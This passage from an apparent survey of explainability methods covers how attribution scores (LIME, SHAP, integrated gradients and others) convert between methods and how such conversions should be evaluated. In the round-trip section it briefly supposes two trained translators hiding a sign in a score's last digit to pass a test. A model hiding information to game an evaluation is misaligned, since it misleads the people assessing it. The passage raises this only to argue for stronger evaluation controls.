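where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The resulting method, ShapleyCAM, needs one more backward pass than Grad-CAM.

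This correction is exact for a quadratic model. For example, it changes the gradient × input attributions of $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) from (1, 1) to the correct (1/2, 1/2). For a cubic model, it can make the attributions worse. It gives (0, 0) for $x_1^2 x_2$ at the same point.

Cai used 12 networks to compare the heatmaps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On ResNet-50, with the layer before pooling as the target, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 on a combined measure of heatmap quality and Grad-CAM scored 78.64. Heatmaps score higher on this measure if they preserve the model's confidence and are coherent and compact. The measure does not include a comparison with exact Shapley values, so it cannot show how good the approximation is.

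### Image LIME and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui found a link that involves actual scores from both families. Their result for linear models, described earlier for black replacement, extends to any replacement color. With coefficients $\lambda_u$, the limiting score of patch $J$ is

$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u \, (x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the image that supplies the replacement pixels. This is the integrated gradients from $\bar{x}$ to $x$, added up over the patch.

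By default, LIME fills a missing patch with the patch's average color, so $\bar{x}$ is a blocky version of the original image. Integrated gradients with a black baseline will therefore give different scores from LIME, even for a linear model. For example, if a patch has two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.6, and the model's coefficient for each is 1, integrated gradients gives the patch a score of 0.8. LIME gives it 0 because the pixels' deviations from their average cancel.

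For a nonlinear model, Garreau and Mardaoui substitute a linear one whose coefficients are the average gradients between $\bar{x}$ and $x$. The formula then gives integrated gradients summed over patches as an estimate of LIME's scores. They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet challenge images by comparing the top patches from each method. The overlap is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either:

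| Network | Images | Overlap of top 5 | Overlap of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 for the top five patches is higher than the 0.05 or so expected by chance, but it means that the lists typically share only two or three of the five. The match was nearly perfect only for a network that classified 35 percent of its images correctly. Garreau and Mardaoui also report that the scores were quite different even where the top patches overlapped.

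Part of the discrepancy comes from interactions. For example, a detector might output 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, with the shape spread over three patches. With black replacement and a wide weighting function, LIME gives each patch about 1/4, which is its Banzhaf value. These scores add up to 3/4, although the output rises by 1. Integrated gradients of a smooth version of the detector would add up to the full rise. The integrated gradients of the detector itself are all 0 because its output changes only in jumps, and the same is true of random forests.

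The estimate is cheap where it works. It took 20 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 1,000 model outputs for a default LIME run.

### Which results provide a translator

C-LIME scores can serve directly as SmoothGrad scores, and vice versa, if the model is continuous and both methods use the same noise distribution and large samples. This conversion is most useful when a model's owner allows queries but withholds gradients.

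Integrated gradients can likewise replace Shapley values with the same fixed baseline if the model is a quadratic function or is linear in each feature separately. The user has to know this beforehand, since it cannot be inferred from the scores. Ordinary neural networks have neither property.

Summing stored pixel-level integrated gradients over each of LIME's patches gives an estimate of image LIME's scores, provided the baselines match. The estimates are exact in the limit for linear models, but for large networks they are a rough guide to the top patches. The conversion cannot be reversed, because the sums do not preserve individual pixel values.

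Local function approximation and the Taylor account describe methods in common terms but don't convert one method's scores into another's. A model with 20 features has 230 Taylor terms of degree one or two, far more than 20 scores can determine. Someone who has those terms can compute the target attribution without the source scores. ShapleyCAM also starts from the network's derivatives, not from a finished Grad-CAM heatmap.

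C-LIME, a perturbation method, exactly matches SmoothGrad, a gradient method, but has no comparable match with occlusion, another perturbation method. For example, at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 1$, C-LIME gives both $x^3$ and $6x$ a score of 6, but their occlusion scores from a zero baseline are 1 and 6.

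## How the success of a conversion is measured

Few pairs of methods have an exact conversion for ordinary neural networks, so most translators can only approximate the target method's scores. Researchers evaluate a translator by comparing its estimates with scores the target method produced. The result depends on the similarity measure, and a translator can score well on every measure without using the source attributions.

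### Measures of similarity

Let $t$ be the target attribution for one prediction, with $d$ features, and let $\hat t$ be the translator's estimate. The mean squared error averages the squared differences. Explained variance, or $R^2$, compares the squared error with that of a constant guess, the target's mean $\bar t$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_i (t_i - \hat t_i)^2, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \hat t_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

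A perfect estimate has an $R^2$ of 1, and an estimate worse than the constant guess has a negative one.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists of scores, treated as vectors. Spearman rank correlation uses only the order of the features. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s rank in the target and its rank in the estimate, and there are no ties, the two measures are

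$$\cos(t, \hat t) = \frac{\sum_i t_i \hat t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_i \hat t_i^2}}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{d\,(d^2 - 1)}$$

Other measures compare only the top-ranked features. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations disagree. Different top features were mentioned by 21 of them, different signs by 19, and a different order among the top features by 18. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined feature agreement as the share of the top $k$ features, chosen by magnitude, that two explanations have in common. Their sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.

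Of the 25 data scientists, 24 thought that raw values from different methods are not comparable. This is a good reason not to compute the squared error between a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value, but it does not apply to a converted attribution, which is supposed to be on the target's scale.

Suppose that the target is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0.05) and the estimate is (0.5, 0.2, 0.15, −0.02). The sizes are roughly right, but the second and fourth signs are wrong. From highest to lowest score, the target's features rank 1, 4, 2 and 3, and the estimate's rank 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. By magnitude both lists rank 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlation is 1. The table also shows what happens if we double the estimate, or take absolute values of both lists:

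| Measure | As given | Estimate doubled | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.067 | 0.175 | 0.006 |
| $R^2$ across the four features | 0.35 | −0.69 | 0.87 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement in the top two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

### What the measures ignore

Cosine similarity, rank correlation, top-$k$ overlap and sign agreement do not depend on the overall scale of the estimate. Cosine similarity can also be used to calculate how much of the squared error comes from scale, because the best possible rescaling reduces the total squared error to $(1 - \cos^2) \sum_i t_i^2$. In the example, rescaling reduces the error from 0.267 to 0.256, so scale accounts for only a small part of it.

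Attribution scores on the wrong scale can lower $R^2$ substantially. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations by rebuilding a model's predictions from them. For each feature, they plot the scores against the feature's value and smooth the points into a curve. They then add up the curves to predict the model's output on new inputs. With LIME, fitting a multiplier for each feature raised the $R^2$ of these predictions from 0.540 to 0.762. With SHAP, it raised $R^2$ only from 0.798 to 0.823. LIME's ridge penalty shrinks its coefficients, so much of the information was present but on the wrong scale. A test of a translator should likewise measure $R^2$ before and after rescaling.

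Large scores dominate squared error and cosine similarity, whereas Spearman correlation weights all ranks equally. Suppose two of 100 features have large positive scores and the other 98 have tiny ones. A translator that gets the two large scores exactly right and puts the rest in random order has a cosine similarity near 1 but an expected Spearman correlation of only 0.06. In a long text or a large image, where most features barely matter, a low rank correlation may only reflect errors in ordering the unimportant features.

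Top-$k$ overlap has the opposite weakness, since it ignores everything below the cutoff and the order above it. Its minimum is also high when $k$ is close to $d$. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features for one dataset. Any two such lists share at least three features, so their overlap is at least 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. Some researchers instead divide the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists, as Garreau and Mardaoui did for image patches, which gives the Jaccard index. Two top-five lists that share three features have an overlap of 0.6 but a Jaccard index of 0.43.

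Taking absolute values makes nearly every measure in the example look excellent because it removes the estimate's main fault, its wrong signs. Selbæk and Hammer report that LIME's standard software stores a sign-reversed copy of its coefficients for regression models, and that code reading the wrong copy inverts every explanation. A translator trained on these inverted explanations would get every sign backwards, and no measure based on magnitudes could detect the error.

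If the target method is complete, another check is whether the estimated scores add up to the output's change from the baseline, which requires no target scores. Here the target scores add up to 0.45 and the estimated scores to 0.83. Multiplying the estimate by 0.45/0.83 corrects the total but slightly raises the squared error, because the main fault is in the signs. A correct total is therefore weak evidence of a correct conversion.

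### Comparisons for a fair test

A similarity score means little until we know what a much simpler procedure would have achieved. Four comparisons cover the main alternatives:

| Comparison | Likely explanation if the translator does no better |
|---|---|
| The source attribution, unconverted | The methods already agreed |
| The average target attribution over the training examples | The translator learned which features usually matter |
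| A predictor that sees only the input | The source added nothing to the input |
| The same translator with shuffled source attributions | The translator ignores the source |

The unconverted source should get the benefit of a single fitted multiplier, or the translator may win merely by changing the units.

Predicting the average target attribution for every input can be a strong baseline. Suppose the target method scores age and weight (5, 0) for one patient and (6, 1) for another. The average, (5.5, 0.5), doesn't distinguish the patients, but it gets an $R^2$ of 0.96 if we pool all four scores, because age scores much higher than weight for both patients. If we instead compute $R^2$ separately for each feature across patients, the average gets exactly 0.

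The input-only predictor matters most when all the attributions come from one fixed model, because the target is then a function of the input, apart from any random sampling in the method. A translator that receives the input can learn this function and ignore the source. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) describes one such predictor, FastSHAP, a neural network that predicts Shapley values directly and generalizes well after training on a large, diverse dataset. A translator therefore has to beat an input-only predictor of similar size, trained on the same examples, to show that the source helps.

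The problem remains when the input is withheld, because the source attributions may reveal the input. The gradient of $x_1 x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, the input in reverse order. At (2, 3) the gradient is (3, 2) and the Shapley values with a zero baseline are (3, 3). Multiplying the two gradient scores and halving the product gives the correct Shapley value for both features, for every input to this model. But the rule works only because it has the formula for $x_1 x_2$ built into it. For $x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), it returns (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1).

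Shuffling the source explanations would not detect this rule, because the rule depends on the source and would fail with the wrong one. A drop in performance after shuffling shows that the translator uses the source, but the input alone might have worked just as well. Comparing the translator with the input-only predictor is the only way to test that.

The method of shuffling also matters. Selbæk and Hammer warn against testing SHAP by averaging the total SHAP scores of nearby inputs to predict the output for a new input. By completeness, each total equals the model's output minus its average output, so invented scores with the same totals would do equally well. A translator could likewise use only the total if its source method is complete. Shuffling scores among the features of one prediction would reveal this, because the total stays the same and so does the translator's output. Swapping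 whole attributions between predictions would hide it, because the total changes and the translator's output changes with it, even though the translator doesn't use the individual scores.

Selbæk and Hammer's experiments show how much such controls can change the interpretation of a result. When they shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, $R^2$ fell from 0.798 to −0.416, so the score depended on the content of the explanations. They also built curves from the model's outputs alone, without using any explanations. With fitted multipliers, these curves reached an average $R^2$ of 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP. SHAP did better on all four types of model, but the curves built without it achieved most of its score.

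Selbæk and Hammer avoid flexible learners altogether in their main test, arguing that a powerful enough learner can supply information that the explanation lacks. A trained translator is itself a flexible learner, so a study that uses one has to rely on controls to detect information that the translator supplied.

### Variation in the target

LIME and KernelSHAP usually use a random sample of perturbed inputs, so a second run on the same prediction gives somewhat different scores. A translator cannot predict this random variation, which limits how high its measured success can be.

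The ceiling can be low. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on a network that sorts scanned documents into types. They kept the image and the settings the same and changed only the random perturbations. The Spearman correlation between runs depended strongly on how they had divided the page into regions:

| Regions | Correlation between runs | Approximate ceiling for a translator |
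|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (patches of similar pixels) | 0.432 | 0.66 |
| SLIC (more compact patches) | 0.792 | 0.89 |
| Boxes around detected text | 0.933 | 0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.99 |

The ceiling in the last column is higher than the correlation between runs because a translator can avoid adding noise of its own. Suppose that each score is an expected value plus independent noise. If the expected values have variance $V$ across features and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between two runs is

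$$r = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}$$

A translator that returned the expected values exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with a single run, and an $R^2$ of about $r$. The formula is for Pearson correlation, so it is only a guide for Spearman correlation.

LIME is also unstable on tabular data. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs of LIME on one prediction of a random forest, each with 1,000 samples and five features selected by lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

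Goldwasser and Hooker used KernelSHAP to explain a neural network's predictions on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features. They repeated each explanation 50 times, sampling 1,000 feature sets each time. Between two runs, the features' changes in rank added up to about 60, or three places per feature. Two random orders of 20 features would differ by 133 on average. They then corrected the estimates using a simple approximation of the model, one whose Shapley values they could compute exactly, which reduced the total to about 20.

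Using more samples raises the ceiling. *Improving KernelSHAP* found that the variance of the scores is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the typical error. Averaging several runs has a similar effect. Under the noise model above, the correlation between two averages of ten Quickshift runs would be about 0.88. Anyone testing a translator can therefore reduce the noise in the target, at least for the test examples.

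Target scores can also be repeatable but inaccurate. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) groups the feature sets into layers, starting with those that contain only one feature or all but one. If KernelSHAP uses only complete layers, every run gives the same scores. These scores may still differ from the exact Shapley values because they come from a limited selection of feature sets. Because the scores are repeatable, a translator could in principle match them perfectly, including their errors.

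The ceiling should use the same metric as the translator's score, so a translator judged by top-five overlap needs a ceiling for top-five overlap. A method can be stable by one measure and not by another. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) therefore proposes one index for whether repeated runs select the same features and another for whether those features keep similar coefficients.

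The ceiling on a conversion's score should not be lowered to allow for differences in settings. *GLIME* (2023) compares LIME explanations of images with six ways of filling in a removed patch, such as black, white or the patch's average color. The Jaccard index between their top features stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. More sampling doesn't remove this disagreement, because each fill defines a different target. If a translator is told which fill to match, the disagreement between fills doesn't account for its errors.

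### New inputs, new models and new data

A translator has to be tested on examples it was not trained on, which can be new in several ways. The easiest test uses new inputs to the same model. The rule for $x_1 x_2$ passes this test perfectly, so passing does not show that a translator works on other models. A translator that passes is still useful for explaining many predictions of one model with little compute.

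Testing on new models means training the translator on attributions from some models and evaluating it on others. Even retraining the same network can change its explanations. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) trained text classifiers from 100 random starting points and found that a significant proportion of the explanations, including LIME's, depended on the starting point. A predictor given only the input gives the same output for all of these models, so it can at best predict their average attribution. This makes new models a much better test of whether the source attribution contributes anything. Networks trained on the same data may still resemble one another, so the input-only predictor remains a necessary comparison.

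Converting explanations for a new dataset is harder still, because the features may change. A translator built for the 20 features of a loan application can't accept a record with 24. A translator that handles every feature the same way can accept it, but to convert the explanations well it must have learned something about the attribution methods, not just about loans. The baseline, the scale of the inputs and the strength of the interactions between features may also change.

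The type of test also determines how much evidence there is. Selbæk and Hammer had 2,000 combinations of dataset, model type and random split, but based their significance tests on one average per dataset. Treating the combinations as independent would have exaggerated the evidence, since different splits share most of their training data. Similarly, 10,000 explanations from one network count as a single example in a test of whether a translator works on new networks.

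### Both directions and round trips

Some conversions work in only one direction. For example, gradients can be converted into saliency maps, but not the reverse. A translator from method A to method B therefore needs to be tested separately from a translator from B to A. Averaging the two scores or reporting only the better one would hide a failure in one direction.

A round trip converts an attribution from method A to method B and back, then compares the result with the original. It requires no target scores, but it tests only whether the conversions preserve information. If one translator doubles every score and the other halves it, the round trip recovers the original exactly, whatever method B is. A perfect conversion from gradients to saliency maps must fail the round trip, because saliency maps discard the signs of the gradients.

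Trained translators could also pass a round-trip test by hiding information. Suppose the correct score in B is the absolute value of the score in A, so 0.9 and −0.9 should both become 0.9. A translator could return 0.900001 for the negative score, and a second translator, trained with it to convert scores back to A, could read the sign from the last digit. The squared error against the correct score would be negligible. Rounding the scores before translating them back would remove the hidden sign and reveal the problem. A round trip is therefore informative only alongside a direct comparison with B's scores.

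### Matching the target and being faithful to the model

A translator that reproduces the target method perfectly will still describe the model poorly if the target method does. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, so testing faithfulness requires the model itself. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications with metrics for explanations, sorted them into 41 groups, and found no standard procedure for this test. A basic obstacle is that researchers rarely know the correct explanation.

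Deletion and insertion are two common tests. Deletion removes the features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation gives the important features the highest scores, the output drops quickly and the area under the output curve is small. Insertion starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is better.

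The deletion and insertion tests can disagree. In the experiments of Telnoff and colleagues, LIME with text boxes did well on both, with areas of 0.031 for deletion and 0.764 for insertion. With Quickshift, the deletion area was also below 0.1, which looks good, but the insertion area was only 0.080. One possible reason is that the network's confidence drops as soon as a few black patches appear on the page, whatever they cover. Deleting regions in random order would test this.

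These tests are also no substitute for comparing a translator with its target. Take the earlier risk score of 3 points for fever and 4 for coughing and sneezing together, where occlusion ranks fever last. Suppose that occlusion is the target, and that one translator reproduces it exactly while another wrongly ranks fever first:

| Translator | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
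|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 0, 4, 7 | 3.67 |
| Fever first | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 3, 3, 7 | 4.33 |

The inaccurate translator does better on both tests because it happens to rank the symptoms in the same order as Shapley values would, and that order scores higher in this case.

Deletion and insertion also have their own baseline, which is whatever replaces a removed feature. Telnoff and colleagues masked regions in black when they ran LIME, and a deletion test that also uses black favors explanations built that way. The earlier experiment by Han and colleagues showed the same kind of effect, since the best methods depended on how the features were altered.

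Some popular metrics fail more basically. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose, by adding noise or shuffling the curves, and counted how often each metric preferred the intact version:

| Metric | What it rewards | Intact preferred, all damage | Intact preferred, shuffled only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores that track output changes when groups of features are replaced | 98.0% | 99.8% |
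| Their own $R^2$ | Accurate reconstruction of the model's outputs | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that change little when the input changes slightly | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Scores that predict the effect of small random perturbations | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Scores concentrated on few features | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Scores concentrated on few features | 32.4% | 28.3% |

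Infidelity usually scored the shuffled explanation as better than the original, and the two concentration metrics scored every kind of damaged explanation as better. The test favors Selbæk and Hammer's own metric, since they damaged the curves it is computed from, but a metric that scores a shuffled explanation as better is still flawed. Max-sensitivity does well in this test but would be misleading for translators, because one that always returns the average target attribution would be perfectly stable.

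### Validating one method by another

Researchers often treat agreement with an established method as evidence that a new one is correct. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists many examples in its online catalogue of metrics. The established method is usually SHAP, though for heatmaps it is often occlusion. The catalogue also includes the main objection, that methods can agree because they share the same biases.

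Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) object more broadly in *Order in the Court*. A ranking of words captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, it is unclear which word should rank first. Two good methods can therefore disagree, and using either as the standard would make the other look unfaithful. They conclude that without a known correct ranking, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

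A conversion aims for similarity to the target, so the objection doesn't undermine the test. But passing the test doesn't show that an explanation identifies everything the model relies on. An explanation that matches occlusion perfectly, for example, can still give a score of zero to a feature the model uses.

### What the impossibility theorems show

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues concern this last step, from an attribution to a conclusion about the model. Suppose a user sees a feature's SHAP value and wants to know whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no SHAP value is enough to tell, because the output would rise in some models with that value and fall in others.

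For any rule for answering the question, let $q$ be the probability that it gives the answer "rise" for this score. The rule is right with probability $q$ for the first model and $1 - q$ for the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so no rule can do better than a coin toss for both models. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply this kind of argument to identifying features that a model should not rely on, and to recourse, which means advising people what to change to get a better outcome.

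When the input and baseline are fixed and the model could be any in the class, no translator can therefore reliably turn SHAP values into even the sign of the gradient. Even a perfect translator into SHAP values would give users scores they can't use to answer these questions.

The theorems describe the worst case over a whole class of models, so they do not apply to a single known model. The rule for $x_1 x_2$ converts gradients into Shapley values perfectly because only one model is possible. The theorems also do not rule out conversions between two complete methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Those conversions are difficult because the two methods divide interactions differently, as shown earlier. Finally, the theorems show only that contributions relative to a distant baseline need not reveal what happens near the input, not that SHAP values are wrong as contributions.

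*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the result as unsurprising, interpreting it as showing that a linear summary cannot capture a highly nonlinear model. It argues that its own theorems are more troubling because they show attribution failing for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it recommends scoring groups of features instead. But this interpretation is incomplete, because the earlier example $a x^n - x$ has only one feature and a simple formula, and its attribution can still have the opposite sign from its slope. This happens because of the distance between the input and the baseline, which grouping features does not reduce.

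Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then querying the model directly. For example, running the model with a higher income shows whether that income would turn a loan refusal into an approval. Answering questions like this requires neither the source attribution nor its conversion.

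## How closely methods agree before any conversion

Agreement studies run several attribution methods on the same predictions and compare the scores without converting them. The results are only indirect evidence about conversion. The gradient and gradient × input often rank features very differently, but multiplying the gradient by the input converts it exactly into gradient × input for any model. Occlusion scores and Shapley values are nearly equal on a model with weak interactions, although neither method's scores determine the other's. Users can often do without conversion when two methods agree strongly, but weak agreement does not show whether conversion is possible.

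### Agreement within and across families

Krishna and colleagues compared four gradient methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients) and two perturbation methods (LIME and KernelSHAP). Their tabular datasets were German Credit and COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two ensembles of decision trees. Only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain the tree ensembles, because trees have no useful gradients.

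On COMPAS, gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly regardless of the model or measure, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients. The other four pairs of these methods consistently disagreed. German Credit showed broadly the same pattern. Gradient and SmoothGrad both measure sensitivity, and gradient × input and integrated gradients both measure contribution. All four are gradient methods, so knowing the family would not have been enough to predict which pairs would agree.

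The strong match between gradient × input and integrated gradients may be partly due to the model. The COMPAS network was no more accurate than the logistic regression (both reached 84 percent), so it was perhaps close to linear, and on a linear model the two methods give the same attributions when the baseline is zero. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was at least as strong on the networks as on the logistic regressions. It was also stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, possibly because 20 features can be ranked in many more ways than seven.

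People see the same split between methods. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, they used the defendant on whom the two rankings matched best, yet participants answered 68 percent of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad reported some agreement, while everyone who compared the gradient with integrated gradients reported some disagreement. When participants had to decide which of two conflicting explanations to rely on, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and gradient × input 7.0 percent of the time when each was an option. Many gave reasons unrelated to the explanations shown, such as a method's popularity for tabular data.

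A method's family predicted agreement better on text, where the model was an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. All four gradient methods had high rank correlations with one another, and even integrated gradients, the outlier, was much closer to the other three than to LIME or KernelSHAP. The perturbation methods were less alike. LIME's correlations with other methods were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were mostly 0.2 to 0.4. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same rank in both lists.

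On ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001. These figures are hard to compare because the first is based on rankings of patches, which came from outlines of the objects in each image, and the second on rankings of individual pixels. An image usually has only a few outlined objects but tens of thousands of pixels. Summing the gradient scores over the same patches would give a fairer comparison.

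Sarpong and Commey recommend checking for such mismatches before drawing any conclusion from a disagreement, first by confirming that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then by comparing how they treat absent features. They remark that it would be strange if a plain gradient and KernelSHAP agreed, since the two compute different quantities.

### Text classifiers and newer transformers

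Neely and colleagues reported in 2021 that most of the methods they tried on text classifiers did not agree. Neely, Schouten and colleagues give the detailed figures in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). They trained a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads text in both directions) and DistilBERT (a small transformer) three times on each of five datasets, and explained 500 test examples per run. Two of the methods approximate Shapley values by averaging over baselines. Grad-SHAP averages integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP averages DeepLIFT.

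Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of words. If two methods put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

when there are no ties, so the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$. The table gives the average $\tau$ for two of the datasets, the IMDB movie reviews and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another:

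| Methods | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

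A $\tau$ of 0.94 means that two methods put 97 percent of word pairs in the same order, and a $\tau$ of 0.09 means they do so for about 55 percent, which is little better than chance. The methods agreed much more on the BiLSTM than on the transformer, and on the BiLSTM they agreed more for single texts than for pairs of sentences.

The methods that agreed best share most of their computation. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both aim to approximate Shapley values, but each was far closer to the method it averages than to the other. On DistilBERT, method family was a poor predictor of agreement, as LIME agreed with integrated gradients more than DeepLIFT did on three of the five datasets. On short movie-review sentences, agreement with integrated gradients was 0.29 for LIME and 0.05 for DeepLIFT. One likely reason is that DeepLIFT handles products of signals poorly, and transformers contain such products.

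Neely and colleagues use these results to argue against a common test of whether attention weights explain a model, which is to correlate the weights with the scores of established attribution methods. If those methods do not correlate with one another, a low correlation between them and attention proves little. Rank correlation can also be low when explanations look alike. In one movie-review sentence, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", but the average $\tau$ was 0.01 because the methods ordered the remaining words differently. Comparing only the top words would reduce this problem, but Neely and colleagues point out that no systematic way of choosing the cutoff works across models and tasks.

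These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and direct measurements of agreement on current language models are harder to find. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 language model failures on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and tested whether altering the highest-scoring parts of the input corrected the output. Two variants of LRP led to a correction in every case, while the plain gradient missed some. This test assesses the quality of each method's scores, but methods can do equally well on it with different scores. The same two LRP variants differed noticeably on the Llama model described earlier.

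*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) measured agreement between GradientExplainer and attention rollout on transformers with 72 input variables. GradientExplainer is a gradient-based tool for SHAP values, and attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. The two methods shared some of their top six variables but ranked many of the others substantially differently.

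Agreement can also depend on whether the comparison concerns one prediction or many. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) applied DeepLIFT and a second gradient-based method to a neural network for physiological recordings. For one randomly chosen event, the two methods' attributions over time correlated only weakly for most channels, but their rankings of the channels' overall importance correlated very strongly. The methods could therefore be used interchangeably to rank channels overall, but not to identify which seconds of a recording mattered.

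Some current protocols discard part of the disagreement between methods before measuring it. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares five methods by the Jaccard index of their top 20 tokens, chosen by absolute score. Two methods that chose the same tokens but gave them opposite signs would agree perfectly by this measure.

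*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods for an analogous task, attributing a language model's output to its training examples instead of its input features. It divided them into four groups by whether they use gradients, the model's internal representations, separate text embeddings or shared words. Agreement was high within groups and consistently lower between them. A method's group was therefore a good guide to which others it would agree with, but these groups are narrower than the gradient and perturbation families, since the methods in each group judge similarity between texts by the same kind of evidence.

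### How much of the disagreement comes from the baseline

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mostly because they measure effects differently, and not because some explain the model better than others. They sort the methods designed for neural networks into four groups:

| Group | Main methods | What the scores measure |
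|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Sensitivity |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient × input, LRP | Contribution relative to a built-in baseline, usually zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to a chosen baseline |
| Shapley-based | Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | Contribution relative to the average prediction |

All four groups belong to the gradient family. The last two resemble the standard version of SHAP, a perturbation method, more than they resemble the gradient.

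A simulation shows what the baseline does. Koenen and Wright generated data from

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

where $X_1$ has mean 0, $X_2$ has mean 2 and $\varepsilon$ is noise, and trained a ReLU network to predict $Y$. Suppose that the network has learned the formula perfectly and that one input has $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2.5$. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives these features 1 and 2.5. With the feature means as the baseline, it gives them 1 and 0.5, so the order reverses.

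This disagreement is easy to convert away. If a model is additive, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, both integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline $x'$ give feature $i$ the score $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$. Moving to another baseline $x''$ changes the score by

$$g_i(x'_i) - g_i(x''_i)$$

which is the same for every input. For $X_2$ the change is always −2. A single prediction with both explanations is therefore enough to find the constants and convert all the others. This works only because the model has no interactions, unlike the earlier product example.

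Adding a constant to one feature's scores can change how features rank within a prediction, but it doesn't change how that feature's scores from different methods correlate across predictions. Koenen and Wright measured both rankings and correlations on the COMPAS dataset. Like Krishna and colleagues, they found that methods disagreed on the rankings within predictions. Across predictions, however, each feature's scores correlated highly between all methods except plain gradients.

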